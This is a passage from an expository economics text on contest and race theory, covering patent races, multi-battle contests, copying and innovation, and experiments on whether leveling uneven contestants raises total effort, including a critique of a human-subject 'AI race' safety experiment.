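Most of the calculations so far assume that contestants choose their effort once, without seeing how their rivals are doing. In a patent race or a tennis match, they can see who is ahead and adjust their effort. Early luck can create a gap in progress between equally able rivals. Drugov and Ryvkin's objections to the discouragement effect concern single-round contests, and the effect is better supported in races.

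Suppose that two equally able contestants compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two battles. Each battle is a lottery contest with a unit cost of 1. The solution starts from the last battle. If each contestant has won one battle, the third is an ordinary lottery for 100, in which each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. In the second battle, the leader, who won the first, gets 100 by winning and a position worth 25 by losing, so the leader has 75 at stake. The laggard gets a position worth 25 by winning and nothing by losing, so the laggard has 25 at stake. The leader therefore spends 14.1, the laggard spends 4.7, and the leader wins three times out of four.

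Total spending is 32.8 in the first battle, 18.8 in the second and 50 in the third, which takes place only a quarter of the time, so the average total is 64.1.

If an outsider unexpectedly evens the score after the first battle, so that the next one decides everything, the contestants spend 50 from then on, instead of an average of 31.3. But if they had known beforehand, neither would have spent anything on the first battle, because winning it would have been worth nothing. Total spending would then have been 50, compared with 64.1 without the leveling. The same leveling therefore raises effort if it is a surprise and lowers it if the contestants expect it.

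### When a small lead is enough

Several early models of patent races assume that a firm's chance of making a discovery depends only on its current spending. No firm can get ahead in such a race, so none gives up because it has fallen behind. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, assume instead that the chance grows with experience. In their simplest model, two firms do research at the same fixed pace, and one started slightly earlier. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to pursue profitably, but not for both.

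The firm that started later then drops out immediately, however small the other's lead. If both kept going, the leader would eventually have enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival, while the follower still expected a loss. The leader would never quit after that point, so the follower would have to quit. The follower can foresee this, so it has no reason to spend money staying in until then. It could never have become the favorite, but it might well have won if it had stayed in, because discovery is partly luck.

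The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader. This can happen if the research has several stages, because a follower lucky enough to finish the first stage early becomes the leader and may even cause the other firm to quit. It can also happen if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower can then catch up before the leader reacts.

Fudenberg and colleagues also analyze a race with such a delay. In each period a firm can stand still, advance one step at a slow pace or advance two steps at a fast pace, and the fast pace costs more than twice as much as the slow one. If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further gets the patent, and a coin toss settles a tie. For example, suppose the patent is worth 100, the slow pace costs 5 per period and the fast pace costs 20. The table shows what happens when the leader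 is one step from the finish.

| Follower's position | What the leader does | What the follower does | Average total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Goes fast | Goes fast | 40 |
| One step behind | Goes fast 60% of the time, otherwise slow | Goes fast 30% of the time, otherwise drops out | 20 |
| Two steps behind | Goes slow | Drops out | 5 |

A follower who is one step behind can draw level only if the leader goes slow. If the leader always went slow, the follower would sprint. If the leader always went fast, the follower would quit, and the leader could then save money by slowing down. So both firms have to vary their pace unpredictably. A follower who is two steps behind needs more than one period to draw level, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. Raising the value of the patent would not bring that follower back into the race.

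Closing a gap of two steps raises spending from 5 to 40 in this example, a much larger effect than in the lottery contest. The effect also depends on how long firms take to observe a rival. As that delay gets shorter, the lead needed to drive out the follower shrinks, until the firms compete only when they are exactly level.

When firms start a race level, they tend to do a burst of research, after which one firm carries on alone. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar conclusion for two players racing to a finishing line. The winner often behaves as if there were no rival, and competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

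### When the laggard keeps going

In other models the follower slows down but doesn't quit. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, add luck to the race and find that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap narrows.

A tug-of-war, in which the prize of 100 goes to whoever first gets two battles ahead, produces the same pattern. Each battle is again a lottery. When the contestants are level, each spends 18.0 on the next battle. When one is ahead, the leader spends 12.3 and the laggard 2.8. The leader has 81 at stake because one more win would secure the prize, whereas the laggard has only 19 at stake because a win would only level the score, with at least two more battles to come.

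Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, shows that competition is not always fiercest when rivals are close. He models two firms that innovate repeatedly in a race with no end. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to secure a lasting lead. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to avoid falling so far back that its rival keeps the lead permanently.

Effort in such a race depends on how much the next step changes a firm's prospects. Suppose a level position is worth 50 to a firm, being one step ahead is worth 55, one step behind 45, two steps ahead 90, and two steps behind 10. When the firms are level, the difference between winning and losing the next step is 10 for each. When one firm is a step ahead, the difference is 40 for both, since the leader will end up with either 90 or 50 and the laggard with either 50 or 10. Both firms therefore have more reason to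 invest when there is a gap, and closing it would reduce their effort.

An endless race may become more or less intense as the gap narrows, depending on where a lead becomes hard to reverse, and that point is difficult to know in advance. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, note that small changes in the assumptions determine whether competition continues or one firm becomes entrenched. Arnold, Möller and Roux, in *The Last Shall Be First*, find that when nobody knows how valuable an innovation will be, leaders and laggards revise their estimates in opposite directions, and the early leader is sometimes less likely to win than the laggard.

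### Copying and step-by-step innovation

Many technology races continue because each innovation is the starting point for the next. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) models an economy in which two firms compete in every industry. A firm that falls behind must catch up before it can try to take the lead. It can catch up through its own research or by copying, which could mean anything from legal imitation to theft.

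Firms that are level with their rivals have a strong reason to innovate, because competition keeps their profits low and a firm gains a lot by getting ahead. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, call this the escape-competition effect. A laggard has less to gain from research, since catching up only brings it into the same low-profit competition.

The 2005 paper gives formulas for a simple version in which nobody can be more than one step ahead. If a leader innovates again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so a leader has no reason to do research. Suppose that a leader earns 50 a year, that laggards and level firms earn nothing, and that producing $n$ innovations a year on average costs $50n^2$. Let $h$ be the rate at which a laggard catches up through copying alone, so that $h=1$ means once a year on average. The research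 rates of a level firm, $n_0$, and of a laggard, $n_{-1}$, are then

$$n_0=\sqrt{h^2+1}-h, \qquad n_{-1}=\sqrt{h^2+n_0^2+1}-h-n_0$$

In the long run, the industry is level for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{n_{-1}+h}{2n_0+n_{-1}+h}$$

Only level firms advance the best available technology, because laggards repeat what the leader has already done. The number of new advances per year is therefore $2n_0$ times that share.

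| Copying rate | Research rate of each level firm | Share of time level | New advances per year | Research spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 17% | 0.34 | 24.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.43 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 56% | 0.46 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 81% | 0.38 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 96% | 0.19 | 0.9 |

Copying has two opposing effects on progress. It brings the firms level more often, which is when they produce new advances. But it also makes leads shorter-lived, so level firms try less hard to get ahead. The first effect is larger at low rates of copying, and the second is larger at high rates, because a firm gains little from an advance that its rival copies almost immediately.

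Spending falls with each row of the table, even where progress speeds up. More of the catching up happens through copying, which costs nothing in this model, and the level firms also spend less. So some copying can raise research output without raising research spending.

As in the three-battle contest, closing a gap once raises spending, while a standing expectation that gaps will close lowers it. If there has been no copying and nobody expects any, the laggard spends 8.6 a year and the leader spends nothing. If the laggard then unexpectedly copies the leader's technology and both believe it won't happen again, together they spend 100 a year until one pulls ahead, which takes half a year on average.

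The 2001 model allows leads of any size, and leaders continue to do research. It too implies that a little copying almost always speeds up growth and that growth approaches zero as copying becomes very easy. A little copying can slow growth only when innovations are not too large and competition between level firms is close to perfect.

The 2005 paper compares its model with data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. At any given level of competition, industries in which firms were technologically closer produced more patents, weighted by citations from later patents. This fits the model, but it doesn't prove that closeness caused the increase. The paper uses privatizations and other reforms to isolate the effect of competition, and these reforms did not separately change the technological gap between firms. The result also doesn't show that closer rivals spent more, because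 patents measure output.

### Protecting leaders who are far ahead

Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, find that the best policy gives leaders stronger patent protection the further ahead they are. The opposite policy, letting laggards copy from leaders who are far ahead and protecting those with small leads, seems natural if level firms innovate most.

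The reason is that a firm with a small lead is also working toward a larger one. If large leads are protected, every firm that might reach one has more reason to do research, including firms only one step ahead. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this a trickle-down effect. Weak protection for small leads still brings firms level often, and it gives a leader another reason to move quickly to a secure lead. If laggards could copy only from distant leaders, firms would instead have a reason not to get too far ahead.

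In their main calculation, the best policy of this kind raises annual growth from 1.86 to 2.04 percent, with fewer people working in research. Weakening protection equally for all leaders lowers growth, whereas a little copying usually raises it in the 2001 model, so the effect of modest, indiscriminate copying depends on the details of the model. In both papers, copying discourages the firms that expect to suffer from it.

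### Why trailing players give up

In a contest made up of several battles, a contestant who falls behind may give up because drawing level isn't worth much. This is clearest when each battle is an all-pay auction. The earlier contest requires two wins for a prize of 100. If each contestant wins one battle, they spend 100 between them on average in the third, so neither expects to profit from it. The loser of the first battle therefore quits, because spending money to win the second would only lead to a third battle with no expected profit. The contestants spend 100 between them on average in the first battle and almost nothing afterwards.

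*Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) shows that when individual battles carry their own prizes, even a large lead doesn't completely discourage the other side. Suppose that each battle won also pays 10. The laggard now has 10 at stake in the second battle, against the leader's 110, and wins it about 4.5 percent of the time. Average spending in that battle is 5.5, but if the laggard wins, it rises back to 110 in the third. A contestant who fights all the way can also end up spending more than the prize is worth.

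Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) ask in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* which rules make contestants spend almost the whole prize when each battle is noisier, as in a lottery. The rules matter even in a very short contest. Each of the following contests can end after two battles, and the prize is again 100.

| Who gets the prize | Chance that the winner of the first battle wins the second | Average total spending |
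|---|---|---|
| First to win two battles | 75% | 64.1 |
| First to be two battles ahead | 81% | 62.8 |
| First to win two battles in a row | 67% | 68.4 |

When the winner needs two wins in a row, a single win by the laggard cancels the leader's progress and puts the laggard one win away from the prize. The laggard therefore has more to gain from winning than if the win only evened the score.

Deng and colleagues prove that this difference determines whether total spending in a long contest can approach the value of the prize. If only the number of wins matters, not their order, total spending stays below the prize by some minimum margin, however many battles the rules require. Early wins have a lasting effect, so one side eventually builds a lead that makes the other give up. If the winner needs many victories in a row, total spending can get arbitrarily close to the full prize but never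 reaches it.

Their general condition is that the leader must have enough reason to keep pushing for the final victory, and the laggard must always have a good enough chance of reversing the lead. A tug-of-war that sometimes returns to a level score at random can meet this condition. Frequent leveling can therefore raise spending in a long race even though everyone expects it. It did not do so in the three-battle example because it made the only early battle pointless, whereas in a long race the leader might still reach the finish before the next reset.

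### Last stands and military races

A trailing player sometimes fights harder than the leader. Deng and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by the economist Alan Gelder, who found that this can happen if the loser faces a severe penalty.

In the lottery version of the three-battle contest, replacing the winner's prize of 100 with a penalty of 100 for the loser doesn't by itself change how the contestants behave. But suppose a loss counts only half as much if it comes one battle later. After the first battle, the laggard will lose 100 if he loses the second. Winning it would lead to a deciding battle that is worth −75 to each side and counts as −37.5 now, so the laggard has 62.5 at stake. The leader would lose nothing after winning the second battle and would face the same −37.5 after losing it, so the leader has only 37.5 at stake. The laggard, who is fighting mainly to put off defeat, spends 14.6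 to the leader's 8.8 and wins the battle 62.5 percent of the time.

Fear of losing may also matter in races between states for military technology. A state might see a small benefit in having better weapons than its rival but a great danger in having worse ones. The simple model from the 2005 innovation paper, in which nobody can be more than one step ahead, can represent this with different payoffs. In one example, research costs are the same as before, there is no copying, and a state gains 10 a year from being ahead and loses 50 a year from being behind, both relative to parity. The laggard then spends 27.1 a year on research until it catches up, after which the two states together spend only 20 a year.

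With the firms' payoffs, catching up raised annual spending from 8.6 to 100. For the two states, it lowers spending, because the laggard has escaped inferiority and neither side gains much by moving ahead. In this simple model, catching up lowers spending if the loss from falling from parity to inferiority is more than about 3.8 times the value of superiority. If superiority is valuable enough, perhaps because it would let one state dictate terms to the other, the states behave like the firms and spend the most at parity. It is also a strong assumption that the leader in a military race has no reason to do research. A real leader might cut back after losing its lead, or might work harder to restore it.

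### Which model fits

The choice among these models depends first on whether progress carries over time. If the chance of success depends only on current spending, there is no lead to close, and only a change in ability or in the stakes matters. If contestants accumulate data, designs or territory, one needs to know how much each has and how much remains to be done.

The next question is whether the laggard can leapfrog the leader. This can happen if the race has separate stages, lucky breakthroughs, secret progress or a new approach that makes the leader's experience obsolete. If none of these exists, the laggard may already have stopped trying, and narrowing the gap may accomplish nothing until the laggard has a real chance of getting in front. In the lottery contest, by contrast, partial catch-up produces most of the extra spending. If leapfrogging is possible, a laggard who is some way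 behind may still be racing hard, so closing the gap would add less.

Finally, check whether the race has an end. If a final prize is close, compare what each side would gain by winning the next step with what it would lose by not winning it. If the race goes on indefinitely, ask how long a lead usually lasts and whether the contestants expect rivals to keep catching up. In that case, estimate the effect of a single catch-up separately from the effect of making catch-ups routine, because one can raise total spending while the other lowers it.

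## Testing the prediction against experiments and field data

To test whether leveling raises total effort, a researcher needs an uneven contest, an even one that is otherwise the same, and a record of each side's effort. Laboratory experiments can provide all three, because the experimenter sets the abilities and sees every choice. In sports and workplaces, the stakes are higher and the contestants have more experience, but researchers usually observe performance rather than effort, and performance also depends on skill, nerves and luck.

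### Tournaments with a handicap

*Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action* (Schotter and Weigelt, 1992) reports an early experiment on leveling. Students played in pairs for 20 rounds. In each round, both chose an effort level from 0 to 100, and higher levels cost more. Each then added a random number drawn from an envelope, and the student with the higher total earned the larger payment.

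*Male and Female Effort Levels* (Guennewig, 1994) reports some of the average efforts. In the even version, theory predicted an effort of 73.75 and the students averaged 77.9. In another version, one student in each pair had to win by more than 25 points to get the larger payment, and theory predicted that both would cut their effort to 58.4. The disadvantaged students averaged 58.7, but the advantaged students barely cut back, averaging 74.5.

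The two sides' total effort was 133.2 with the handicap and 155.8 without it. Removing the handicap therefore raised total effort by 17 percent, less than the predicted 26 percent, and most of the increase came from the students who had been disadvantaged. Guennewig repeated a shorter version of the experiment at Eastern Illinois University and also found less effort with the handicap. Disadvantaged women reduced their effort more than disadvantaged men did.

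Schotter and Weigelt also studied gaps in ability by making effort cost one student a multiple of what it cost the other. To level these contests, they required the low-cost student to win by 25 or 45 points. In an earlier version of the paper, Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) report that this raised effort when the cost disadvantage was severe and lowered it when the disadvantage was slight. One possible reason is that a large head start more than makes up for a small gap and so gives the high-cost student the advantage.

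### Unequal abilities in a lottery

*Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) tested the lottery contest on 192 students in Munich. Each student received 600 points per round and could spend them on lottery tickets. The prize was 200 points for the first 20 rounds and 1,000 for the last 10. Everyone got one ticket per point in the even contest, but the leader got two per point in the uneven contest. The table compares the predictions with average spending in the later rounds of each part.

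| | Predicted, prize 200 | Observed | Predicted, prize 1,000 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contestant, even contest | 50 | 60.3 | 250 | 260.3 |
| Leader, uneven contest | 44.4 | 58.7 | 222.2 | 259.0 |
| Laggard, uneven contest | 44.4 | 54.0 | 222.2 | 191.2 |
| Total, even contest | 100 | 120.6 | 500 | 520.6 |
| Total, uneven contest | 88.9 | 112.7 | 444.4 | 450.2 |

The gap lowered total spending by 7 percent with the small prize and by 14 percent with the large one. The theoretical prediction of 11 percent in both cases was roughly right, but the prediction of who would cut back was less accurate. Compared with evenly matched contestants, laggards spent 27 percent less when the prize was large, while leaders spent about the same.

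With the large prize, theory predicted that leaders would spend 27.8 points less than evenly matched contestants. The estimated drop was 1.4 points, but its standard error was 21.5, so the data don't rule out a drop of the predicted size.

March and Sahm suggest that leaders keep spending because they expect to win and fear the disappointment of losing. But their formula implies that a leader twice as able as the opponent still spends at least 9 percent less than a contestant in an even match, if the two contestants' expected chances of winning add up to 100 percent. The explanation works better if leaders are overconfident.

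All these figures are for spending. Output, measured in tickets, was higher in the uneven contest with the large prize, even though spending was lower. Contestants bought about 709 tickets, compared with 521 in the even contest, because the leader got two tickets for each point.

In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues (2021) found the opposite for spending. They compared two-player lottery contests in which the contestants had unequal budgets, unequal abilities or different prizes to gain. Total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that it was even higher than between equals. Leaders behaved much the same in every version. Laggards spent more than equals when their disadvantage was in ability, but less when it was in their budget or how much they valued the prize.

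In a second study, Fallucchi and colleagues varied the size of the ability gap. Some laggards gave up, while others matched their opponents' effort. Closing the gap might therefore make the first group try harder and the second group relax, so the effect on total effort would depend on the size of each group.

Other lottery experiments mostly find that laggards cut back, with less agreement about leaders. March and Sahm summarize several of them:

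- Lisa Anderson and Beth Freeborn found no significant difference between an even contest and one with a two-to-one gap. Their design mainly reveals how the abler contestant behaves.
- Bettina Rockenbach and Marcin Waligora, two of Fallucchi's co-authors, found in an earlier manuscript that a two-to-one cost gap made laggards spend much less but hardly affected leaders. With a four-to-one gap, both spent less.
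- Miguel Fonseca found that both sides spent less than equals when one was 2.3 times as able, though the prize was only 20 pence.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe another experiment, by Hart and colleagues, in which unequal valuations made no significant difference to total effort but unequal budgets lowered it. Fallucchi's result is hard to reconcile with the others. Both his experiment and March and Sahm's used two-player lotteries, so the type of contest does not explain the difference.

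### Why contestants spend more than theory predicts

Subjects in contest experiments often spend more than they should if they care only about money. Sheremeta (2013) reviews this evidence and finds significant overspending in lottery contests and all-pay auctions, but average effort close to the theoretical prediction in tournaments.

A common explanation is that people enjoy winning. *It's not how you play the game, it's winning that matters*, Fonseca's working paper, suggests this as the reason for overspending in unequal lottery contests. March and Sahm's even contests fit the idea remarkably well. If winning is worth an extra 41 points on top of the prize, the formula for a lottery between equals gives 60.3 for the small prize and 260.3 for the large one, exactly what the students spent on average. (The match is partly luck, because both averages have a margin of error.)

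Subjects' budgets also affect their bids. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam changed how much subjects could spend while keeping the predicted bid the same. Bids rose when the budget went from low to medium and fell when it went from medium to high. An experiment that gives leaders and laggards different budgets may therefore change their behavior for reasons unrelated to ability.

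Overspending does not necessarily spoil a test of leveling. In a lottery with a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1 and 2, the contestants spend 44.4 in total, compared with 50 in an even contest. If winning is worth an extra 20 to everyone, these totals rise to 53.3 and 60, so the cost difference still lowers spending by 11 percent.

The result can reverse if the laggard particularly enjoys beating a stronger opponent. Suppose this enjoyment is worth an extra 60 to the laggard, and the leader gets no extra value from winning. The laggard then spends 39.5 and the leader 24.7, a total of 64.2. The leader spends almost the same as in an even contest while the laggard spends much more, the pattern Fallucchi and colleagues found. Closing the gap here would lower total spending because it would remove the laggard's extra satisfaction from winning.

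### Helping the laggard in an all-pay auction

*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tested the bid caps and tie-breaking rules that Che and Gale and Szech had proposed for all-pay auctions. Each contest paired a leader, for whom winning was worth 180, with a laggard, for whom it was worth 60. The 240 participants, mostly undergraduates in Bonn, played 40 rounds in changing pairs and swapped roles halfway. The table shows average bids in the later rounds of each role.

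| Rules | Leader's bid | Laggard's bid | Total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective cap | 33.3 | 12.4 | 45.7 | 40.0 |
| Cap of 29, fair tie-break | 25.2 | 20.2 | 45.4 | 58.0 |
| Cap of 53, fair tie-break | 35.2 | 17.5 | 52.8 | 40.0 |
| Cap of 53, leader wins one tie in six | 25.7 | 26.1 | 51.9 | 80.3 |
| Cap of 53, laggard wins every tie | 27.0 | 31.2 | 58.2 | 68.6 |

Helping laggards led them to bid more. With a cap of 29 and a fair tie-break, their average bid rose by 63 percent, but leaders bid less and the total stayed the same. A cap of 53 with the leader winning one tie in six was predicted to double the total, but raised it by only 14 percent, which is not statistically significant. *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016), a working-paper version, gives a more optimistic account in its abstract, which states that caps can improve revenue.

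Mistakes explain part of the shortfall. With a cap of 29, both contestants should always bid exactly 29, so any mistake lowers the total. Leaders bid the cap 84 percent of the time and laggards 68 percent, while 22 percent of the laggards' bids were zero. Without an effective cap, mistakes can raise or lower the total, and the contestants bid more than predicted. As a result, the predicted gain of 18 from leveling disappeared.

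Many leaders also gave up and bid zero when the rules let them win only one tie in six, although almost any other bid would have earned them more on average. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues show that an ordinary dislike of losses cannot explain this, since it would not lead both sides to bid zero so often. They think it more likely that participants reasoned only a step or two ahead about what their opponents would do.

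The experiment had only six independent groups of participants for each set of rules, so it could have missed a modest gain. It also tested biased rules while the leader still valued the prize three times as much as the laggard, so the results do not directly show what happens when a laggard becomes more able.

### An experiment on an AI race

Hoertnagl, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2023) point out that experiments with unequal contestants typically use contests without a time dimension. There is much less experimental evidence on races, in which a gap can open between contestants who started out equal.

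Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race of this kind online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a participant could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half steps. The unsafe choice also had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

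Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback, which wiped out the winner's earnings from the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. One who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

Both of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. They expected fewer unsafe choices with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but the shares were 56.4 and 55.8 percent, respectively. They also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and its participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time.

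The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, comes from exploratory analysis. It also depends on the statistical model and on what the two players did in the previous round. The next table converts the paper's coefficients into the change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step a player is ahead. A negative number means players who are behind take more risks.

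| Choices in the previous round | Main model | Main model with first-round choice added | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −21% | −26% | −25% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +23% | +19% | +7% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −4% | −8% | +11% |
| Both unsafe | +28% | +23% | +35% |

After two safe choices, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The coefficients are −0.238, −0.296 and −0.286, with p-values of 0.113, 0.048 and 0.064, so only the second is significant at the 5 percent level. After two unsafe choices, the sign reverses, and players who were ahead took more risks. Two unsafe choices were more common than two safe ones, since participants chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time.

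A simpler model estimates a single effect of being ahead, regardless of what happened in the previous round. Its coefficient is +0.106, so each additional step of lead is associated with 11 percent higher odds of an unsafe choice. Adding the first-round choice to the model reduces the coefficient to +0.065. Neither coefficient is significant at the 5 percent level, but both have the opposite sign from the effect in the paper's title.

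Leaders are also more likely to be people who like unsafe development. An unsafe choice gains an extra half step, so the player in front must have chosen it more often. This could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind.

The rival's behavior predicts unsafe choices better than the size of the lead does. In the simpler model, the odds of an unsafe choice are 2.4 times as high after the rival has made one. This estimate also depends on the model. In the preregistered analysis, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to unsafe choices than others, the corresponding odds ratio for a player who chose safe development in the previous round is only 1.3 and not quite significant.

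If trailing players do take more risks, the rules of the game could be the reason, rather than fear of falling behind. Only a player who wins or ties for first place can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up can choose unsafe development at no risk and earn 1.4 units more per round. In a real race, an accident might also harm the company that came second, or people outside the race.

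The experiment measures how participants traded safety for speed, not how much two unequal developers would spend in total. It does not directly test leveling, because all the participants had the same abilities.

### Performance outside the laboratory

Professional darts comes close to a natural experiment because tournament draws randomly pair stronger players with weaker ones, and a player's scoring does not directly depend on what the opponent does. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) uses data from 4,776 matches in about 150 tournaments between 2010 and 2020.

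Weaker players performed worse as the ability gap widened, even when the gap was only moderate. Stronger players performed somewhat better, especially in the first half of a match, although under the standard account they should relax. Brox and Goller suggest that favorites may choke in close matches, or may try harder because losing to a much weaker opponent would be embarrassing. If choking is the reason, closing the gap could make a favorite perform worse without any change in effort.

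Incentives do seem to matter in darts, though. Favorites played worse when their next opponent was likely to be strong, which made winning the current match less valuable. Giving the weaker player a head start improved that player's performance without harming the favorite's, and the benefit was greater when the gap between the players was wider. The head start result is encouraging for leveling, but it covers only one kind of advantage within a match.

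Brown's 2011 study of professional golf found that other players performed worse when a superstar, Tiger Woods, took part. Other researchers later re-examined the evidence and disputed the finding. Even if it is right, it concerns the other players' scores, not the combined effort of Woods and his rivals.

Chowdhury and colleagues cite several other studies of sports. Sunde found that a wider gap in ability between tennis players discourages the weaker player more than the stronger one. Franke found that amateur golfers play better under handicap rules. In horse racing, making favorites carry extra weight gives the other horses a better chance of winning, but that would happen even if every horse and jockey tried as hard as before.

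Brox and Goller describe a study of sales departments by Chan, Li and Pierce, in which differences in ability hurt a firm's performance when workers earned individual rewards and helped when they earned team rewards. The result for individual rewards fits the case for leveling, since such rewards are closer to a contest. With team rewards, able workers have a reason to help their colleagues. In a study of commercial logo design contests, Gross found that some competition made designers more creative, but very intense competition made them less so.

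### How much total effort changed

To make the laboratory results easier to compare, the table shows the percentage change in total effort when experimenters made a contest more even or replaced an uneven contest with an even one.

| Experiment | Change | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schotter and Weigelt, tournament | Remove a 25-point handicap | +26% | +17% |
| March and Sahm, lottery with prize of 200 | Close a two-to-one ability gap | +12.5% | +7% |
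| March and Sahm, lottery with prize of 1,000 | Close a two-to-one ability gap | +12.5% | +16% |
| Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, all-pay auction | Cap bids at 29 | +45% | −1% |
| Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, all-pay auction | Cap bids at 53 and let the leader win one tie in six | +101% | +14% |

The evidence for leveling is fairly good in the tournament and in March and Sahm's lottery, where total effort rose moderately. It is weakest in the all-pay auction, where theory predicts the largest gains, although that experiment changed the rules rather than the contestants' abilities. Fallucchi's lottery is an exception, since closing the ability gap there would have lowered total effort.

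Discouragement is also much more common among laggards than among leaders. In most of these studies, leaders kept up their effort and cut back mainly when the gap was large or when new rules favored the other side. There is therefore more evidence that leveling works by bringing discouraged laggards back into the contest than by making complacent leaders try harder.

None of the experiments in the table added a third contestant, so they do not test whether closing a gap raises total effort more than adding one does.

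## Working out what a theft changes

A laggard that steals from a leader may get methods that make all its later work easier, which is how laggards caught up in most of the examples so far. It may instead get a finished product, which makes its own work no easier. A laggard that can steal also has less need to do research. Winning may be worth less too, if everyone expects more theft. These changes affect total effort differently, and some reduce it.

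### Stolen methods

A stolen method, such as a better manufacturing process or a record of failed experiments, makes the next unit of output cheaper. In the lottery contest with a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1 and 4, a laggard that steals all of the leader's methods lowers its unit cost to 1. Total spending then rises from 32 to 50, as it would if the laggard had invented the methods itself.

Catching up would gain the laggard 21, so it would spend up to that much to get the methods. The leader would lose 39, so it would spend up to that much to keep them secret. Spending on spies and security adds to the contest's total cost. If the leader spends 20 on security and it prevents the theft, total spending is 52, slightly more than if the laggard had stolen the methods at no cost.

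### A stolen product

Copying a finished product gives the laggard a head start. Suppose that both contestants have a unit cost of 1, and that their chances of winning depend on everything they hold, including head starts of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first contestant stops adding output when

$$100\,\frac{x_2+h_2}{(x_1+h_1+x_2+h_2)^2} = 1$$

and the second stops when the same condition holds with the labels swapped. Both conditions can hold only if the contestants end up with equal amounts, which are 25 units each. Total new effort is therefore

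$$x_1+x_2 = 50-h_1-h_2$$

as long as neither head start is above 25. Drugov and Ryvkin include this contest among their examples, as one in which higher types lower total effort.

If only the leader has a head start of 10 units, the leader adds 15 units and the laggard adds 25, for a total of 40. If the laggard then copies the leader's 10 units, it too needs to add only 15, and the total falls to 30. Each has an even chance of winning before and after the theft. The laggard's expected profit rises from 25 to 35, and the leader's stays at 35 because its rival ends up with 25 units either way.

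A theft hurts the leader if the head start is large. With a head start of 36, the leader has no reason to add anything, while the laggard adds 24 units and wins 40 percent of the time. If the laggard copies all 36 units, neither side adds anything and each wins half the time.

The laggard may also have a higher unit cost, which the theft does not change. The next table again uses unit costs of 1 and 4 and shows what happens when the leader has a head start of 10 and the laggard copies it.

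| Situation | Leader's new output | Laggard's new output | Total spending | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head starts | 16 | 4 | 32 | 80% |
| Only the leader has 10 units | 6 | 4 | 22 | 80% |
| The laggard copies the 10 units | 11.6 | 0 | 11.6 | 68% |
| The laggard copies the 10 units and the methods | 15 | 15 | 30 | 50% |

The 10 copied units are more than the laggard would have chosen to produce at its own cost, so it stops producing. The leader now faces a stronger rival and nearly doubles its new output. Total spending falls by almost half, although the leader's output alone would suggest that the theft had intensified the contest. If the laggard also gets the methods, total spending rises, but only from 22 to 30.

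In an all-pay auction, copying a product has the opposite effect. Suppose again that both unit costs are 1 and only the leader has a head start of 10. The laggard will never produce more than 100 units, so the leader can guarantee a win by adding 90. The leader therefore expects a profit of 10, the laggard breaks even, and together they spend 90 on average. If the laggard copies the 10 units, the contest becomes even and their average total spending rises to 100. With a head start of 60, copying would raise that total from 40 to 100.

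In an all-pay auction, only the difference between the contestants matters, so equal head starts cancel out. In a lottery, finished units on both sides make each new unit a smaller part of the total, so contestants have less reason to add more. Whether a stolen product raises or lowers effort therefore depends on how decisive the contest is.

### A prize that copying makes smaller

If rivals will copy whatever the winner builds, the winner can't charge as much for it, so the prize is smaller. Spending is proportional to the prize, so if a share $s$ of the prize survives, two equally able contestants in a lottery spend a total of $50s$. With unit costs of 1 and 4, total spending is 32, and full leveling raises it only if more than 64 percent of the prize survives.

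The table gives the share of the prize that must survive for full leveling to raise each total.

| Laggard's unit cost before the theft | Spending, lottery | Output, lottery | Spending, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 64% | 40% | 25% |
| 9 | 36% | 20% | 11% |

When the gap in ability is small, leveling raises spending in a lottery only a little, and even a slight loss in the value of the prize outweighs that gain.

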